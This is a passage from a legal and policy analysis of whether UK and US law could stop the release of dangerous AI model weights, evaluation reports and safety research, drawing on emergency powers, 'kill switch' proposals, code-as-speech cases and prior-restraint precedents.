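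**Release B.** Publishing success rates is fairly safe because a score does not improve a model. Publishing the test tasks is riskier, since a developer could use them to train a better hacking model, which would make the publication "materially connected" with the improvement. The evaluator could argue that a reasonable expert would have published them, especially if similar tasks were already public. Preparing the tests may be riskier than publishing the results, because an evaluator that trains a model further to find the limit of its hacking skills could commit the intentional offence.

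**Release C.** Clause 13 of the bill would require the Home Secretary to make developers filter their training data so that models do not gain precursor skills. The university group uses much the same method, so publishing its filter would help developers comply. But the group also tries to restore the dangerous knowledge to show that its method works. If it restores only scattered facts in a small model, the model still cannot design a weapon by itself, and the offence should not apply. The same experiment on a highly capable model could be a crime, and being part of a safety project would not be a defence.

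Under the bill, the Home Secretary would have six months after it became law to set up a system to protect people who report accidents, provided they had taken approved precautions. The offences would start after three months, so researchers could face prosecution before that protection existed.

### Powers already available under the Civil Contingencies Act

If a dangerous model appeared suddenly, ministers could act under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 without waiting for a new law. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption to health services, energy, money or communications. The event can happen abroad, and the emergency need only be about to occur.

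The King, on ministers' advice, can then make emergency regulations, or a senior minister can make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including banning specified activities and confiscating or destroying property. Ministers could therefore try to ban the company in release A from posting its weights.

Ministers can make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent, existing law is inadequate, and each measure is proportionate to the emergency. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, which gives effect to Article 10. Breaking them carries at most three months in prison, which might not deter a well-funded company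 determined to publish.

Ministers would have a plausible case against release A if they had evidence that attackers were ready to use it against hospitals. A high score on a hacking test would not be enough by itself, because the Act requires an actual or approaching emergency. A ban on the report in release B or the paper in release C would be very hard to justify, unless the report contained a working attack that defenders had not yet had time to block. The government relied on public-health legislation rather than these powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ministers might hesitate to use them for a software release.

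### The "kill switch" amendments

Sobel had already tried to add an emergency power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government's bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. In spring 2026, he proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems posing a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

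The amendment would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The government would have given operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. This protects operators better than clause 29 of the superintelligence bill does, although "as much notice as possible" could mean very little in an attack. The amendment also defined superintelligence differently. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the term would cover AI that can undermine national security by itself, evade human control and destabilise relations between countries.

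Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

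The Cabinet Office's objection is strong for open weights. A shutdown could stop British data centres from running the model in release A, but it could not stop computers in other countries from running it, and it would not make publishing the model unlawful. The objection is weaker for an attack run from a British data centre, one of the cases that ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, gave in support of the amendment. A shutdown could stop that attack even if the model remained available abroad.

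### The government's additions to the cyber bill

The government's own proposals work mainly through the organisations that use technology. In the summer it proposed letting ministers give essential services binding directions about risky suppliers. A direction could require extra security or a phased withdrawal, or in the most serious cases ban the service from acquiring a supplier's products, according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. Ministers might use this power to stop a hospital from adopting a Chinese open-weight model, but the developer could still publish the model and everyone else could still download it.

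On October 19 the government proposed a further clause, this one on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed regulations and consultation will follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause would extend. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. She writes that if an energy company built a system on an open-weight model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a more modest power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He complains that the clause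 is too weak because companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

The minister did not settle the matter when MPs debated the bill in late November. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked him for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. The later regulations will probably matter more than the clause. On either reading, the power is to investigate and test, and neither writer describes it as a power to forbid publication. Even Smith's reading would create a problem mainly for release A, whose developer might have to answer for a model that a British power company had downloaded without telling it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming" on December 1, so a publisher should check whether it has become law and which regulations are in force.

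### What Parliament and the government want next

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, has asked for much more. *Guardrails for growth*, its report published on November 18, 2026, identifies ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment and "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release". The committee was right to list these two separately, because safeguards for an irreversible release have to apply before the upload, so they are more likely to delay harmless models as well.

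The committee also recommends considering a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside new offences of misusing models. The offences would punish the attacker who used release A. The duty could be much more demanding for publishers, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. The committee accepts that British law has limited reach here, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, both open and closed.

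Ministers have been more cautious. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September they were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The plans that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament on October 12 did not include such a power. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised better government cyber defences and preparations for serious incidents involving AI agents, and said the cyber bill might be changed. He also confirmed that AISI was testing new models before release, which still depends on the developers' cooperation.

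In a speech about the plans, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

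Burnham took a more urgent tone on November 30, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled. He warned MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on it. But his main proposal was an international agreement. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He also wants the compact to keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors". To pursue that aim seriously, governments would have to decide whether developers could still publish the weights of their most capable models.

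## Deciding whether US courts would treat weights as speech

An American publisher who receives a stop order can argue that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech. The answer would determine how closely a judge examines the government's reasons, which often decides who wins. It would not settle a case by itself, because the government may restrict some speech.

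### How closely a court examines a restriction

Judges choose among three main levels of scrutiny.

| Level | When it applies | Who must prove what | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | The law does not burden speech | The challenger must show that the law has no rational link to any legitimate aim | The government nearly always wins |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message, or restricts commercial speech such as advertising | The government must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary | Either side can win |
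| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech for its message or subject | The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The government rarely wins |

If officials forbade the company in release A to post its weights, and their only evidence was a high score on one hacking test, the order would almost certainly survive rational-basis review. Under intermediate scrutiny, officials would have to show that attackers could do real damage with the model and that withholding it would reduce that damage. Under strict scrutiny, they would also have to explain why milder measures, such as delaying the release while defenders repaired their systems, would not work.

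The choice between intermediate and strict scrutiny depends largely on whether the government is targeting a function or a message. A council that bans loudspeakers after midnight is targeting noise, whereas one that bans using them to criticise the mayor is targeting a message. A ban on posting models that can take over a computer network by themselves targets a function. A ban on models that explain how to grow a dangerous virus is harder to classify, because the harm occurs only if someone reads the explanation and acts on it. A developer could plausibly argue that this ban targets content, so officials may find it easier to defend restrictions on models that can hack than on models that provide biological knowledge.

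### The encryption cases

Courts first faced these questions in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Programmers write software as source code, which people trained in the programming language can read. A computer then converts the source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros that it can run.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department for permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing source code printed in the book. Officials cleared the book but not the disk. In 1996 a federal trial judge in Washington assumed that the First Amendment covered the disk, found that the government was concerned with what the code did, and upheld the restriction. *Code as Speech* (Camp, 2001) records that the appeals court sent the case back after the law changed. *Karn* therefore has little authority today, but officials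 could still take the same approach to AI by restricting a developer's weights and not its paper.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department classified it as a munition. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, found that cryptographers used source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method precisely, and that colleagues could compile the code to test whether the method worked. She held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

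The government had argued that code falls outside the First Amendment because it can control a computer. Fletcher replied that even "one drop of 'direct functionality'" would then strip speech of protection. But she kept her holding narrow and said much software surely is not expressive. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted to use it rather than discuss it.

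Nelson's point would apply more strongly to release A than it did to Bernstein's source code for Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything because he had left out an essential component. The company in release A would be posting a finished, working model.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide in *Bernstein* whether the First Amendment protects object code. Fletcher wrote in a footnote that the court expressed "no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about its expressive uses in cryptography. Mark and Scher therefore overstate the decision when they write that the court declined to give object code First Amendment protection, and the government has no precedent in *Bernstein* against unreadable code.

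The Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein isn't binding precedent either, even for developers in California, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court sent the case back to the lower court in 2000. Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Later judges can still borrow Fletcher's reasoning.

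Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce officials said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but might need one for an electronic copy. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote that courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, not when they decide whether it is speech. He called for intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them.

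Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. His ruling still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it concerns source code and does not mention anything like weights.

### From DVD copying to 3D-printed guns

The Second Circuit considered object code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that forbids trafficking in such tools. The court held that both forms of code could be speech when one programmer shared them with another. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, because Congress was targeting the program's ability to unlock a disc.

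*Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It is the best appellate support for the idea that code can be speech even if few people can read it. But Corley lost, and a court could uphold a ban on posting weights for the same reason, even if it accepted that weights are speech.

The latest case concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department, citing arms-export rules, told the company to take its files down. Because of the risk to national security, the Fifth Circuit refused to block the department, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*), and the company settled with the department in 2018.

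New Jersey then made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed sued. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but said that courts cannot assume it does. They must consider:

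- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The *Junger* court compared code with a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because a score always serves expression, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She noted that robbing a bank might be the best way to teach someone how to do it, but that this does not give anyone a right to rob banks. She also wrote that laws against distributing ransomware or destructive viruses do not automatically violate the First Amendment. Officials defending an order against release A would cite that passage.

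Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was too vague. It listed types of gun files without explaining what each one did, which ones the New Jersey law covered or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had invited the company to add those details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the files were speech or how closely to examine the law.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by the company's lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026), argues that Krause considered function too early. The lawyers say a court should first accept that code which communicates information is speech, and consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit observed that every appeals court to address the issue had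 treated writing code as speech. That remark carries limited weight because the government had conceded the point.

In September the justices asked New Jersey to respond, which can be a sign of interest, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to take the case. Until the Court intervenes, Krause's test binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. A Florida trial judge adopted it within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as good news for technology companies because it confirms that code can be speech. The ruling is less encouraging for a company that posts weights, which would first have to prove that the weights express something.

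### The argument that weights are not speech

Mark and Scher distinguish the algorithms used to train and run a model from the weights that training produces. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and study them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them. But nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one, and the weights instruct a machine. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that weights resemble object code and probably fall outside the First Amendment.

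They compare a model to a skyscraper, which can express an architect's ideas but also needs lift shafts and fire exits. The plans for a fire exit communicate something to the builders, but a city can regulate fire exits without raising a First Amendment problem.

The legal support for this argument is weaker than it seems, because the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is speech and the Second Circuit later said it can be. But the practical observation is hard to answer. According to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, proposed a presumption that the First Amendment covers any act meant to make a listener understand something through the conventional meaning of what the speaker says. Source code passes because its commands have agreed meanings, but a single weight has none, so a file of weights might fail even this generous test.

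### The argument that weights are speech

The best reply is that scientists learn from weights even though they don't read them like text. Researchers can trace which parts of a network make it recall a fact or refuse a request, then change those parts to check their explanation. They cannot run these experiments if they can only send questions to a hosted model. Fletcher made a similar argument for protecting source code, which other cryptographers could compile to test the author's claims.

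This argument is more convincing for a researcher than for a company releasing a product. Krause's test depends on the particular use of the code that a restriction burdens. A laboratory that posts a small model so that others can check its findings has good evidence of an expressive use. The company in release A could point to the scientists among its downloaders, but the government would reply that most of them just want to run the model.

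Developers can also argue that a model's function is expressive. A language model produces text, and its developer decides during training how it should discuss politics or respond to a distressed user. Blackman and Flores cite Justice Barrett's view, in a 2024 case about social media, that an algorithm may simply carry out people's expressive choices. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a language model, although they doubt that it gives the model any rights. A developer might argue that if the government cannot ban the text, it should not be able to ban the tool used to write it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because the tax singled out the press.

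That argument works well against a ban on all language models but less well against a ban on one dangerous skill. Moonshot's filtered Kimi model could still hold a conversation. If the company in release A could filter its training data similarly, an order aimed at hacking skills would leave most of the model's expressive uses available. The company would have a stronger case if it showed that removing the skill also damaged the model's ability to explain computer security or write ordinary software.

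The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. An American who wants to download GLM-5.2 could therefore bring a claim even if its Chinese developer could not. But *Lamont* concerned printed material, which is plainly speech, so the downloader would still have to persuade the court that weights are speech, or that a ban on weights cuts readers off from the text a model produces.

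Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech either. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's death. The trial judge said the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

A court might avoid deciding whether weights are speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it.

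The Court found that Congress acted to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to the app's content. It gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. IEEPA's informational-materials exemption, which had helped TikTok in 2020, did not apply because Congress had passed a separate statute.

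A judge could treat release A in much the same way. The government would argue that its concern was attacks on computer networks, not any message in the model's output, and that it should not have to wait until an attack disabled a hospital's systems. If officials had good evidence of the model's capabilities, the judge might uphold a restriction on the release even under intermediate scrutiny.

The company could still distinguish the TikTok case from its own. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app, whereas the company in release A is not under foreign control. TikTok could also have continued to show the same videos under a new owner, but a ban on open weights would end public access to the files. A hosted version would only partly replace them for ordinary users and would be a poor substitute for researchers.

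The quality of the evidence could matter even more. Congress banned TikTok after years of investigation and negotiation, whereas Commerce published no technical finding when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under the standard Martin set out in *Junger*, officials would have to show that the danger is real and that the restriction is likely to reduce it. If people could already download a comparable model, the company could argue that blocking its own release would achieve little. The short lag AISI measured between closed and open models could support that argument, but officials could reply that even a few months would give defenders time to prepare, which might be enough under intermediate scrutiny.

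### A 2026 ruling on information about models

The main First Amendment ruling on AI regulation in 2026 concerned what developers must publish. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026).

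Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they could help customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. The state had asked the court to treat the law as an ordinary factual disclosure rule, which would have faced a more lenient test. Bernal also warned that xAI might eventually win. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The ruling treats a factual description of a model as speech, though it does not decide whether weights are speech. That treatment helps the evaluator in release B, whose report also describes a model. An independent evaluator that is not selling anything has a good argument that its report is not commercial speech. If a court agreed, a ban on its findings would probably face strict scrutiny.

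### Why the report and the safety paper are safer than the weights

The evaluator's success rates and written findings in release B are speech under any of these decisions. If officials banned them because attackers might use them to choose a model, the government would be objecting to what readers could learn, so it would have to justify the ban under strict scrutiny.

A test task that describes an attack in writing is still text, and the *Bernstein* court considered English instructions even closer to the core of the First Amendment than source code. A task that includes a working program for breaking into a network is more functional. Even if the evaluator showed that other scientists need the program to reproduce its results, a court might let officials restrict the program but not the rest of the report. The evaluator might reduce that risk by replacing the working attack with a harmless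 demonstration.

The paper in release C is ordinary academic speech. Researchers wrote the accompanying source code for other researchers, so it resembles Snuffle and Junger's programs. It would probably satisfy Krause's test too, provided the group explained how scientists use the code to check the method. Others can easily reverse the code, which could help justify a narrow restriction, but the code would still be speech.

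If the university group also posts the altered weights, its claim to speech protection is less certain for them than for the paper and code. The group would still have a stronger claim than the company in release A, because other laboratories need the weights to test whether the dangerous knowledge is gone. But a judge could protect the paper and code while allowing officials to restrict the weights.

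For release A, the company has a serious argument that its weights are speech, but it should plan for the possibility that a court rejects it. Even a court that accepts the argument will probably apply intermediate scrutiny, unless officials reveal that they object to the model's opinions or to the information it provides. Under intermediate scrutiny, the outcome would depend heavily on evidence about what attackers could do with the model.

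The company should prepare its evidence before it sues. Bernstein submitted statements from cryptographers explaining how they used source code, whereas Defense Distributed refused to add details about its files. To defend open weights, the company could submit statements from scientists who had used earlier releases, with examples of what they learned and why a hosted model would not have been enough. It should also explain which expressive uses the model would lose if the company removed the disputed skill.

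## Testing an order that stops publication in advance

Under the First Amendment, American judges presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. The government can therefore sometimes punish a publication that it had no right to stop. The presumption protects only speech, so the company in release A could not rely on it if a court decided that weights are not speech.

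### What the Supreme Court requires

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let officials ask a judge to close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against the *Saturday Press*, which had accused the Minneapolis police chief of working with gangsters. The judge permanently barred the owner from publishing anything similar. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that officials could still sue for libel, but the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication.

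Hughes allowed some exceptions, including obscenity and incitement to violence. In wartime, he wrote, a government could also stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. An enemy who learned a sailing date could sink the ship within days, and punishing the publisher afterwards would not save anyone on board.

In June 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused by six votes to three. The Court's short joint opinion holds that the government had not met its "heavy burden". The six justices in the majority explained separately what would have met it.

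| Justices | What would justify an order |
|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | Nothing: they saw no room for government restraint of the press |
| Brennan | Proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart and White | Certainty of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people |
| Marshall | Authority from Congress, which had twice refused to give it |

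Lawyers usually cite Stewart's test. Only White joined his opinion, but five justices supported a standard at least that strict, because Black, Douglas and Brennan would have demanded no less.

The standard is very demanding. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he voted for the newspapers. Brennan objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" cause harm, and he would not have allowed even a temporary order on that basis. Officials would face the same objection if they said only that release A might help attackers.

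The government's best reply is that it now has a statute. White rejected the 1971 order "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", and Marshall thought Congress had to decide. Officials could cite export law, or a new law such as the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed it. Although a statute gives officials authority to act, it cannot lower a constitutional standard. A publisher who defeats an order might also still be prosecuted after publishing, as White warned the newspapers.

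### The hydrogen-bomb article

Eight years later the government had a statute to rely on. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources, according to EBSCO, and wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy, asking it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication.

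The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which controls what it calls restricted data. This covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless officials have declassified the data. Lawyers describe restricted data as "born secret" because the Act applies no matter who produced it. The Act makes it a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

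On March 26 Warren issued a preliminary injunction, to last until the court's final decision. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that a country would need advanced industry and skilled scientists to do it. But he found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature and could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government on this point. Warren added that a delay could be valuable even if other countries were bound to succeed eventually, since Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had arrived too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

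Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make and called the difference between them the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. His order covered only those details, so the magazine could have printed the rest of the article.

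The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren proposed mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. The two sides did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction the same day.

The case encouraged other people to look for the secret. Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, spent a week in public libraries and wrote about how thermonuclear weapons work. In a recording from Minnesota Public Radio (1979), Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, says the court order prevented him from even saying whether Manning's article was accurate. Two government weapons reports had also been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. One contained all three key concepts in Morland's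 article.

In June the magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Warren refused. He held that declassifying the reports by mistake did not put them in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He found the press articles too vague and speculative to matter, since only Morland had described all three concepts accurately and in detail.

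The magazine also asked for an early appeal, but an appeals judge partly denied the request and the hearing remained scheduled for September 10, more than five months after the injunction, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (1979). That month another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter about the bomb's design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer from California. The government then asked the court to end the injunction. *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the restraint at six months and nineteen days.

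### How much the case helps the government

Other judges do not have to follow Warren's ruling, because he was a trial judge and no appeals court decided whether he was right. In its own account of the case, *The Progressive* claimed the government dropped the case because it expected to lose the appeal. Mark and Scher consider it unclear whether the Supreme Court would have upheld the injunction. Their caution seems justified, since the *Press Connection* letter had given the government another reason to drop the case.

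Warren's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. He found that the article "could" help some countries build a bomb sooner, and he treated the time saved as direct and immediate damage. But any country that used the article would still have needed years of work. If saving a hostile reader time counts as immediate damage, the government could stop much technical writing.

Warren's comparison of mistakes is just as open-ended. Suppose officials believe that a biology paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. A judge who reasoned like Warren might stop the paper, because the average toll would be 1,000 deaths. Under Stewart's test the judge would have to allow it, because the attack probably won't happen. Warren's approach is reasonable for a danger as extreme and well understood as the hydrogen bomb, but it is much harder to control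 when the officials who want the order also supply the estimate.

Still, the case gives officials a precedent for restraining private work that draws on public sources. The government argued that public facts can become dangerous when an author collects and combines them, and Warren gave weight to the expertise Morland needed to do so. Officials could make the same argument about the list of dangerous topics in release C. Their main difficulty is that the Atomic Energy Act names the information it protects, but no similar statute covers hacking skills or knowledge of pathogens.

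### Two secrecy laws that already cover private work

The restricted-data rules are still in force, although prosecutors rarely use them. Mark and Scher explain that a public trial could reveal more secrets and that prosecutors tend to use the Espionage Act even when a leak includes nuclear data.

An AI evaluator could break these rules without seeing a government document. If it wrote test questions and reference answers on the design of nuclear weapons, they might be restricted data from the moment it wrote them. A group that compiled a list of nuclear topics for a model to forget would face the same risk. The statute's phrase "all data" might also cover the weights of a model that can reproduce a weapon design, though no court has decided whether it does. Consulting the Department of Energy before publishing such material is sensible, but it may not prevent a court order. *The Progressive*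 was under one ten days after it consulted the department.

A public notice from the US patent office (USPTO, 2025) describes how the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If the head of an interested agency believes that disclosing an invention would be detrimental to national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The office cannot publish the application or grant the patent while the order is in force. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it. Orders range from export restrictions to a ban on all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

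The government issued 356 new invention secrecy orders in fiscal year 2024, up from 125 the year before, and 6,471 were in force at the end of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The latest total is 6,543, according to the video *Your patent sucks*, which adds that 18 of the orders issued in fiscal 2025 were "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions by private people or companies without government involvement. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance.

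The Act matters most to the university group in release C, because universities often apply for patents before their researchers publish. If the group applied to patent its method, an agency could seek a secrecy order that would also prevent the group from publishing the paper. The group could avoid this by publishing first. American law generally gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but the group would lose the right to patent the method in many other countries.

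### When officials may require approval first

The Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases were about particular texts. A licensing scheme instead requires everyone who wants to publish a certain kind of material to get permission first, though officials may approve most of it. Courts sometimes accept such schemes if they include strict safeguards.

The leading case involved film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's film board. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the scheme left filmmakers at the board's mercy. In an earlier case, a distributor had waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final one. The Court held that a censorship scheme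 needs these safeguards:

- the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film;
- within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court;
- any restraint before the court rules must be as brief as possible and only keep things as they are;
- the court must reach a final decision promptly.

In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before officials had to go to court. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days before a developer could contest the facts in court, which is close to the delay the Court rejected. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have failed the *Freedman* test because it had no end date and Anthropic would have had to bring the lawsuit itself.

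Even a scheme with every safeguard might not justify holding back a safety paper. Justice Brennan wrote the *Freedman* opinion, but in the Pentagon Papers case he said it did not apply, because film censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, while the newspapers' material was plainly protected. On that view, officials cannot justify holding back a protected paper just by promising a quick hearing.

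Some licensing schemes need fewer safeguards. A city can require a permit for large events in a park because it is managing the use of the park rather than judging what people say there. A court might treat a licence for models that can carry out cyberattacks the same way, but would be less likely to if officials decided each application by reading the model's answers.

### Proposals to classify AI research and license models

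Mark and Scher apply this distinction to classifying dangerous AI research, including work done outside government, and to licensing model releases. They favour both policies but expect classification to be much harder to defend in court.

There is a historical argument for secrecy. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold some results on nuclear fission, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The example shows that withholding one result can slow a rival down. But those physicists were a small group who chose to keep quiet, whereas AI researchers are numerous and work in many countries, including China.

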